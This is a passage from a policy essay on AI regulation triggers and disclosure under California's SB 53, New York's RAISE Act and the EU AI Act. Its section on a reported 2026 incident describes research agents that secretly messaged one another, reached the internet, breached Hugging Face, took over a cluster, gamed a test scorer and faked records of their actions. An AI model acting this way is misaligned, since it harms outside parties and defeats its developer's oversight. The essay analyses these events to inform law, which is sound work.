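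Training compute also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model a developer runs. Osogami observes that when many agents attempt the same task, at least one is more likely to find a harmful shortcut. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 100 copies does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

### What to include in the count

Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions that a legal definition must answer. One is whether repeated work should count twice, since training runs often fail and restart from a saved point. Another is whether to count compute used to test an experimental technique that brings no improvement. They worry that US states will answer these questions differently, and that companies will choose whichever counting method keeps them below the threshold.

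The Commission has shown that a regulator can settle many of these questions. Its guidelines exclude safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data from the compute count, and they allow estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was slightly over 10^25. An error of that size could decide whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it. It hardly matters for models far above the threshold, and frontier training runs have grown about fourfold each year.

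Automated research is a harder case. Suppose a covered model discovers a much more efficient design, and its developer uses it to train a new model below the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the old model's compute should count towards the new one. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". That wording doesn't settle whether compute counts when an AI system learns the lesson and applies it.

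### How a fixed line erodes

Even if everyone agreed on the count, better methods would reduce the compute needed for any given ability. Suppose a capability first takes C operations to reach, the legal line is T, and the compute needed falls by a factor e each year. (Here e is not the mathematical constant 2.718.) After t years a developer needs C/e^t operations. Setting this equal to T gives the time until a new model with the same capability can stay below the line:

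t = ln(C/T) / ln(e)

For a capability that first takes 5 × 10^26 operations, the results are as follows.

| Yearly fall in compute needed (e) | Time for the need to halve | Years until below 10^26 | Years until below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 3 months | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The rate of 3 is the best supported. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor between 1.8 and 5.3. Over that range, the Californian threshold would last between about 1 and 2.7 years in this example. But they measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill such as hacking could fall faster or more slowly.

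The higher rates are less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed models from many different tests on one scale and found faster improvement than earlier work, though broadly consistent with it. A rate of 6 is just beyond the fast end of the 2024 range. A rate of 16 is three times that fast end and is best treated as a stress test. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, so one exceptional year might reach 16, but a jump of that size would not repeat every year.

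The formula also assumes that new methods work equally well at every model size. Heim and Koessler note that some work better on larger models, in which case small models would catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations stays above both thresholds permanently, but a later model with the same ability can fall below them because it takes less compute to train. If the first AGI comes from one of the largest training runs, as Heim and Koessler's argument would suggest, a compute threshold covers it. The threshold then misses models from companies that reach the same ability a year or two later with less compute. It misses the first AGI only if an unusually efficient method produces that system.

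### Why the same line also covers too much

Some capable models fall below the threshold, but a growing number exceed it. Heim and Koessler report that the price of machine-learning computation halves about every 2.1 years. A training run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $19 million four years later, within reach of many more companies. The largest runs are also growing. If the largest run today used 5 × 10^26 operations and that figure kept quadrupling each year, the largest run in two years would use 8 × 10^27. California's threshold would then cover models trained with only an eightieth of that compute.

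In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of only one model in the EU with officially reported training compute above 10^25 FLOP, and estimated that there were a few others. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission likewise says that only a handful of developers have such models, but warns that this could change. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that as the group grows, officials with few technical staff will spend their time on unremarkable models.

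The complaints that a compute threshold misses too many models and that it covers too many depend on different ideas of danger. If danger begins at a fixed ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, the number of dangerous models below the threshold grows each year. If the newest models are the main worry, because nobody yet knows what they can do, the threshold covers a growing number of familiar models. Both complaints can be right, since AI presents both kinds of risk.

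SB 1047's $100 million minimum addressed only the second complaint. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the minimum would have been the stricter condition. As computing became cheaper, it would have exempted larger and larger training runs. That would have protected small companies but strengthened the first complaint.

### Moving the line

One response is to update the compute threshold. The EU Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". In California, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to AGORA's database entry for the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

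However, the two ideas of danger call for opposite updates. California would have to lower its threshold from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years to keep covering models with a given ability, as the compute needed for that ability falls threefold each year. It would have to raise the threshold to 1.6 × 10^27 over the same period to keep pace with the largest training runs. These thresholds differ by a factor of 144, so somebody has to decide what the threshold is for before anyone can calculate the right number.

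Both laws lean towards raising the threshold. The Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" to rise as models improve. California asks for definitions that apply to models and developers "at the frontier". Its legislature openly accepted the drawback, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

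The speed of updates is a smaller problem. A yearly review would be fast enough if efficiency improved threefold a year, but at the higher rates, models with a given capability could fall below the threshold between reviews. California's department can also only recommend changes to the legislature, which might not act.

### Adding capability tests

Officials could instead look at what a model can do. The EU Act already allows this, because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations of training compute, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output. The Commission could in principle have designated a model like o1-mini.

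Designating a model below the threshold depends on someone noticing it first. Developers must report models above the threshold or risk a fine, but they have no duty to report models below it. For those models, the systemic-risk duties begin only when the Commission tells the developer of the designation. Designation therefore works best for models that are already on sale and widely known, and poorly for unannounced ones.

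A lower compute threshold could help if crossing it required only a short notification and a standard set of capability tests, with heavier duties for models that scored well. Heim and Koessler recommend something close to this, with light duties attached to crude measures and heavy duties to precise ones. The lower threshold would cover more efficient models without treating each one as dangerous. But this approach depends on good tests, and Wang and colleagues find that results on general benchmarks are often a poor guide to performance on real tasks.

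### Counting autonomous steps

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes regulating how long an agent may act without human involvement instead of relying on computation. He reasons that developers can recognise and block single harmful actions, but nobody can be sure that thousands or millions of carefully chosen actions are safe in combination. His simplest rule extends the limit gradually. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions have very low risk, agents may take 100 in a row. After enough experience at 100, they may take 101.

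This trigger has advantages over compute. It applies equally to small and large models, however they were trained. A regulator can use the agent's own records to see what it did, without measuring its effects on the whole world. The rule also accounts for how risk can build up over many actions. If each action had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, 100 actions would carry a risk of about 0.01%, but a million would carry about 63%.

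Yet an "action" is no easier to define than a training operation. An agent could write a program that performs a million steps and then run it as a single action. It could also stop at the limit and leave notes for a second agent to continue. Osogami regards saved results as a similar obstacle to limiting inference compute. Experience with 99 actions is also weak evidence about 100 if the agent is waiting for a good moment to misbehave, a possibility Osogami himself raises.

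The trigger would also miss harms that need no autonomy. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, and a model might give that help in just a few answers to a person's questions. A limit on autonomous steps could therefore supplement a compute threshold but not replace it. Because of the failings of compute thresholds, Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to the companies that build the most advanced systems, whatever methods they use.

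## Dangers that arise before release, and rules that apply to companies

A law can cover the right models and still apply too late. Product rules often take effect when a company puts something on the market, because that is when customers first face the risk. The second premise of the argument against narrow regulation is that this is too late for advanced AI, because a capable model can cause harm while its developer is still training it, testing it or using it in-house. This premise can now be checked against a real case from July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers.

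### European law before release

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research and testing before release, for models as well as systems. The Act also excludes systems and models built and used only for scientific research. Its recitals justify these exclusions by the need to support innovation and respect the freedom of science. This is reasonable for most AI, since an unfinished hiring tool on a researcher's computer, for example, cannot turn anyone down for a job.

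A developer's own use of a finished model is harder to classify. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reads the exclusion in Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, inside or outside the company. On that reading, the exclusion ends once a company starts using a new model to write its software. Training and testing the model before that point would still fall outside the Act.

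General-purpose models have separate rules, some of which apply earlier. For example, the duty to notify the European Commission can begin before training ends. But according to *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. So a company that plans to sell its model deals with the Commission early, while one that plans to keep its model in-house can argue that the Act does not cover it. Apollo Research also considers the law on in-house use uncertain.

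### California's rules on internal use

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) explicitly mentions internal use, but some of its duties begin at release. It defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. A developer must publish a report on a new model only when it deploys the model.

Large developers have other duties that apply sooner. Their published safety frameworks must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The frameworks must also describe how they secure unreleased model weights and review safeguards before using a model "extensively" in-house. Developers must follow their frameworks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services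 a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The law does not say how thorough these assessments must be. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously. The public also cannot check the results. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their internal-use assessments, but amendments replaced this duty with confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

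### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the events that led to the breach began in May, when OpenAI was training several research models it did not intend to release. Many copies of a model worked as agents on separate tasks, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another and the internet. On 12 May, an agent left a message for others in a shared internal service, and on 26 May, an agent reached the internet.

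An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. In early July, heavy agent activity brought the shared service down. OpenAI's security staff closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, but the leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

By 8 July the agents were in contact again. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards because the tests measured hacking ability. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Meanwhile, agents took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and an OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on 19 July. The company linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and announced this on 21 July.

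The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. An unreleased model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

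Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at those seven days. Their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own response, so the evidence about May comes mainly from OpenAI. That evidence is unflattering enough to be credible, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

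### Which duties applied

The table assumes that the models had passed California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Stage | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training, May and June | OpenAI's framework must address internal use and the security of unreleased weights | Article 2(8) excludes development; the rules on general-purpose models arguably do not reach a model that the company never meant to sell |
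| Tests and attack, July | OpenAI must follow its framework and summarise any internal-use assessment on its chosen schedule | Article 2(8) excludes testing; any product already on the European market keeps its usual duties |
| Aftermath | OpenAI must report the event if it is a "critical safety incident" | A duty to report is doubtful for the unreleased model |

New York's law had not taken effect. Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, so their laws would have raised the same question.

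Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to catastrophe. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that every part of this definition was debatable and that the increased risk was the hardest to establish. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

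KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes further and reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. But this exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking. There is also more evidence of deception now than Arnold and Llerena had in July. Greenblatt reports that agents faked some records of their own actions, although they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. A court might therefore disagree with the state official, but companies can hardly be expected to treat such an uncertain duty as clear.

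The case strongly supports the timing premise for European law, but only partly for Californian law. SB 53 was in force throughout and named the risk that materialised, a model circumventing oversight. Its weakness was that it let OpenAI decide what to do about that risk. If the company broke a promise in its own framework, it broke the law, whether or not it had to report the hack. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general has announced an investigation. At the August hearing, the chair of the state assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

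A duty to report earlier might have helped. If California had required developers to report an agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 days, the deadline it already sets for critical incidents, a report on the event of 26 May would have been due on 10 June, a month before the breach. Writing it would also have forced someone at OpenAI to connect what one team had seen with what another team was responsible for. The report would have prevented the attack only if OpenAI or the state had then acted on it.

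In August, OpenAI itself asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but apparently not the agents' secret messages in May or their takeover of OpenAI's own cluster, although the company also asked for stronger protection of internal systems. OpenAI made the request with only days left in the legislative session.

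There is still a good argument for excluding research. Developers need to test dangerous abilities before release, and a law that burdened them for every alarming result would discourage them from looking. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies send periodic reports, which could be anonymous and aggregated, and reserving urgent notices for severe events. Authorities would then learn about models that are not available to the public, and developers would not have to seek permission for each experiment.

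### Applying the law to the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based trigger is a broader solution. It would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Because planned spending counts, a company can have duties before it starts training a model. And because the trigger depends on spending, nobody has to decide whether a particular test is a form of deployment.

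The duties would also no longer depend on what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust models, combine them and connect them to other software, so a report due at each "new" release is either endless work or easy to avoid. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in the systems it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk of severe harm.

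They also describe dangers that rules about models tend to miss:

- A foreign government steals a powerful training method from a poorly guarded company and uses it to build its own models.
- An employee whom the company failed to vet sabotages its safety systems.
- A company quietly abolishes the internal body that was meant to prevent such failures.
- A capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons works with a weaker model that does.

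In the last example, tests of each model alone could miss the danger. The Hugging Face incident was similar. Agents that OpenAI had assigned to separate tasks pooled their discoveries and achieved more than one agent could have alone, using infrastructure that the company had failed to secure. The warning signs were then lost between OpenAI's teams. Testing one agent in isolation would have shown little of this, but a rule about how the company monitors its agents and shares warnings would have addressed it directly.

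But a company-level trigger adds no protection by itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it could be paired with requirements ranging from basic disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power stations receive, and they do not choose among them. If the sample trigger had been law in July but companies only had to publish a yearly statement, the attack would probably have happened anyway.

### Banks as a model

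Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. American law regulates drugs mainly one product at a time, which works because drugs take years to develop and manufacturers seldom do anything that makes a drug more dangerous after it ships. Banks provide services continuously, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Much of banking law therefore applies to the institution rather than to each product, and larger institutions often have stricter duties.

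AI developers resemble banks in this respect. Hundreds of millions of people may rely on one company's models, and a new way of tricking those models can put them all at risk on the same day. A developer can also change a model after release, so checking it once is not enough.

The comparison with bank regulation is weaker for measuring risk. A bank's debts are a fair guide to how much others would lose if it failed, but a research budget is a much poorer guide to what an AI system could do. Governments also have established ways to contain a bank failure, such as guaranteeing deposits, but they cannot undo a foreign government's knowledge of a stolen training method. An AI law could choose which companies to regulate the way bank regulators do, but it could not supervise them the same way without inspectors whose skill and access matched those of bank examiners.

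### Revenue or research spending

American states have identified large developers by revenue rather than research spending, and both California's law and Utah's failed bill set the threshold at $500 million. California counts gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and the full duties of its law apply only if the developer has also trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold.

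California's law is thus a hybrid that covers developers based on a property of their models and assigns heavier duties based on a property of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan had discussed such designs, including one in which training a single very large model would bring all of a company's risky activities under the law. The choice between revenue and research spending matters most for unusual companies, such as the last three hypothetical developers in the table.

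| Developer | California's full duties | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Established AI company: $5 billion revenue, $3 billion AI research, 10^27 operations | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with no product: no revenue, $2 billion AI research, 3 × 10^26 operations | No | Yes |
| Retailer with one large model: $50 billion revenue, $400 million AI research, 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Yes | No |
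| Efficient small laboratory: $20 million revenue, $150 million AI research, 5 × 10^25 operations | No | No |

This start-up shows a serious flaw in revenue triggers. Companies usually earn revenue after releasing a product, so a revenue trigger brings back the timing problem that the rules on internal use were meant to solve. California would still require the start-up to report critical safety incidents, and to publish a basic report if it released the model. But the state would not require a safety framework or summaries of internal risk, even if the start-up used its model to design a more powerful one.

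Fast growth causes a smaller delay in when the rules apply. A company whose revenue rose from $100 million in 2025 to $3 billion in 2026 would not be subject to California's full duties until January 2027. The sample trigger avoids this delay by counting planned spending, though a regulator would need access to the company's budget to check the planned amount.

### Small, divided and foreign developers

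Neither trigger covers the small laboratory in the table, and lowering them enough to include it would also bring in many harmless companies. A spending threshold becomes less effective over time, much as a compute threshold does. Suppose the first company to reach some dangerous ability spends $3 billion, and the cost then falls by two-thirds each year. A rival could reach the same ability for $1 billion a year later and for about $330 million the year after that. Actual costs might fall more slowly, because better training methods do not lower researchers' salaries.

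Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. They suggest a second company-based law if the number of such developers stays manageable, and otherwise see a case for heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They doubt that strict controls on who may possess powerful models would work without close international coordination, and they worry that such controls would restrict personal liberty. They still think the largest developers need rules, because the most advanced systems would bring their own dangers, such as more sophisticated deception.

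This defence works if frontier abilities appear first in expensive laboratories, because the law then gives the authorities some warning before cheaper copies appear. If a small laboratory develops such abilities first with a new method, the company trigger provides no warning.

A company could also try to escape a $1 billion threshold for AI research spending by splitting itself up. Four subsidiaries that each spend $300 million would fall below it, though together they spend $1.2 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with such tricks. Banking rules, for example, can treat companies under common control as a group, and courts sometimes hold owners responsible for a company that exists only on paper. They add that any attempt would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. California has largely closed this gap for revenue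 by including the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

Cooperation between independent companies is harder to regulate. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company refines it with another 4 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 operations exceeds California's threshold. However, the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself used or intends to use. On a literal reading, neither company qualifies, and adding up the revenue of affiliates makes no difference because the companies are not affiliated.

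Rules are hard to enforce against foreign developers. California's definition does not require a developer to be based in the state, but officials would struggle to enforce the law against a company with no staff, customers or assets there. The EU has more leverage over foreign companies that want to sell to Europeans, because it can set conditions for access to its market. It has the least leverage over a company that uses its model only in-house and sells nothing in Europe. Agents in a foreign laboratory could still attack victims elsewhere over the internet, which is how agents attacked Hugging Face.

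## Disclosure and incident reporting

A law can cover the right companies early enough and still achieve little if it only makes them publish documents. California, New York and the EU all rely heavily on disclosure. A developer publishes a safety framework, which explains how it will look for severe risks and what it will do about them. In theory, journalists, researchers, employees and officials then compare the framework with the company's conduct, and if the two differ, a prosecutor sues, customers leave or a regulator intervenes. A company that expects this has a reason to keep its promises.

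*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends an approach in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials verify that evidence. It presents this as a response to uncertainty, since detailed rules might lock in bad practice but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies also hold much of the technical expertise. The approach fails if a company's framework contains no definite commitments, if outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its commitments, or if nobody acts on a breach.

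### The duties in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies and how it responds to safety incidents. The developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators with each new model it releases. According to the text in AGORA's database, companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

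New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The Carnegie Endowment welcomes this as an alternative to conflicting state laws. It also means New York's law shares any weakness in California's framework requirement.

In Europe, the AI Act sets the duties and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. The code's text, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks for more detail than California does. A company that signs the code must say what level of risk it would accept, which safeguards each level would need, and when it expects its models to reach the next level. It must settle this framework at least two weeks before a release. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the company must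 also send a report on the model before release to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Company writes and publishes it | Company writes and publishes it | Company writes it and notifies the AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
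| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours from discovery | 24 hours from discovery | No separate deadline among those above |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on critical safety risks | No protection in the final act | Leaves the EU's general whistleblower rules in place |

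New York's 72-hour reporting period begins once a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if the company has not acknowledged it. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes this wording, which avoids a possible loophole in California's law. A company in California might argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its investigators reach a conclusion.

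But a shorter deadline makes no difference if an event doesn't meet the definition of an incident. New York copied California's definition, and California officials decided that the Hugging Face hack didn't need to be reported under it. A spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never intended to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Such an attack fits better under the European category of a serious cybersecurity breach, which BCLP lists with a five-day deadline, but it is doubtful that the reporting duty covers an unreleased model.

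California's law requires every developer of a frontier model to report critical incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to large developers, a gap that summaries of the law tend to miss. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue must therefore report incidents, but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't.

### Promises that a company can rewrite

SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework explaining whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but it prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The statute requires a company only to describe how it "approaches" national and international standards and independent assessments, although Brookings writes that frameworks must show alignment with those standards and include such assessments. A company could apparently comply by writing that it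 hires outside assessors when it considers them useful.

Because SB 53 makes the framework binding, it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that passes a specified hacking test, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards". Documents could prove that the first developer broke its promise on a particular day, but the second promise is so vague that it can hardly be broken. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording, even to a company that intended to run the hacking test anyway.

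A developer can easily withdraw a definite promise, as Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, did in February 2026. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

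There is a serious argument for Anthropic's change, since a pause by one company may let a less careful one take the lead. But a company with a large lead loses little by pausing, so the old pledge mattered most in a close race, which the new version exempts.

SB 53 would not have prevented the change even if the pledge had been part of a framework required by the statute. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval, and from then on it has to follow only the new version. The law also doesn't require a company to put its most demanding promises in that framework rather than in a separate voluntary policy. It does forbid a company from secretly breaking a promise in its framework while the promise stands, or from dropping the promise without eventually giving a public reason.

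The European code sets a higher standard because a signatory must keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art" and record how and why it changed. This requirement would stop one company from falling far behind the rest. It would be less effective if all the leading companies weakened the same promise, since their practice largely determines what counts as state of the art.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

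SB 53 had its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity level in the company's Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone cause significant harm by hacking. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

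These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model at the high cybersecurity level. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

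OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. So even on OpenAI's interpretation, the need for the safeguards depended on an ability the company could only estimate.

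The complaint supports part of the theory behind disclosure. An outside group with no special access compared two public documents and found a possible breach within days of the release. The law excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework. OpenAI would therefore have to persuade a court that its reading was correct, not just that it held that reading in good faith.

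No court has decided the point. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or lawsuit over the complaint appears to have become public since. The investigation Attorney General Rob Bonta later announced concerns the Hugging Face hack. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company, which chooses its own safety plan and has to be honest about it.

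### Who can verify a company's claims

The Midas Project could make its comparison because OpenAI had published both documents. Outsiders have no such documents for risks that a company assesses and manages internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will therefore depend on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

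The text of SB 53 supports the critics more than it supports Ziosi and colleagues, who write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company, test a model or order a change. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and would have to use general investigative powers to find evidence. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

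The public learns even less about incidents. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information, and New York must do the same from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Because so few companies are at the frontier, a report detailed enough to be useful might reveal which one had the incident.

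Secrecy is useful here because a detailed account of an attack could help someone repeat it. But customers and journalists then cannot respond to an incident unless someone chooses to tell them. KQED contrasts this with California's rule that hacked companies must reveal data breaches. The Next Web reported that on 3 August the chief executive of Hugging Face called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents.

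Officials responded to the Hugging Face attack because of voluntary disclosure and journalism, not because of an SB 53 report. In a multi-state letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its testing environment was isolated. The letter cited articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware.

Employees can supply some of the missing information. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

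These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices an agent on the internet might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but a model's alarming behaviour may not be one. The internal channel can also be slow, because the company only has to share the warnings with its directors once a quarter.

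New York's final act leaves out the whistleblower protections and outside audits that earlier drafts contained, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The act does charge large developers to fund oversight, which may help the new office hire people who understand the reports. The text the New York State Senate published also includes a section on rulemaking authority. California's Office of Emergency Services may write rules under SB 53 only to accept equivalent federal reporting standards in place of the state's.

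The EU has the strongest formal powers to check a company's claims. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). No information request under these powers appears to have become public, so there is no outcome to judge. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter doubted that the AI Office had enough staff. They recommended 100 people for its safety unit and observed that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

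### What disclosure and registration can establish

Even a well-staffed authority needs an agreed way to judge what companies tell it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. It warns that a proposal may not match the harm it targets. It also identifies three obstacles common to all four approaches: deciding which agency should enforce the rules, keeping their scope from growing too broad, and choosing standards when experts disagree about how to measure qualities such as trustworthiness.

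Anyone can check some of the disclosures California requires, such as a model's release date and the languages it supports. A claim that the model is unlikely to escape its developer's control is much harder to check because there is no accepted test for it. The disclosures that matter most for AGI are therefore the hardest to verify, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on one of them.

Registration requires less, because a developer only has to tell an authority that it has a certain kind of model. The EU, for example, requires developers to notify the Commission of models above the compute threshold. Registration is feasible while the list stays short. The code's drafters assumed that its safety chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

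A register is useful because officials can use it to see which companies to question, even though it doesn't show how a model behaves. SB 53 has no registration duty, so a company with little revenue could train a frontier model and use it in-house without telling the state that the model exists. If something went wrong, officials might not know which companies to ask.

### Deadlines that start at discovery

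A reporting deadline cannot help until someone notices the incident. The time before the authorities hear of it has two parts:

time until the authorities know = time to discovery + time from discovery to report

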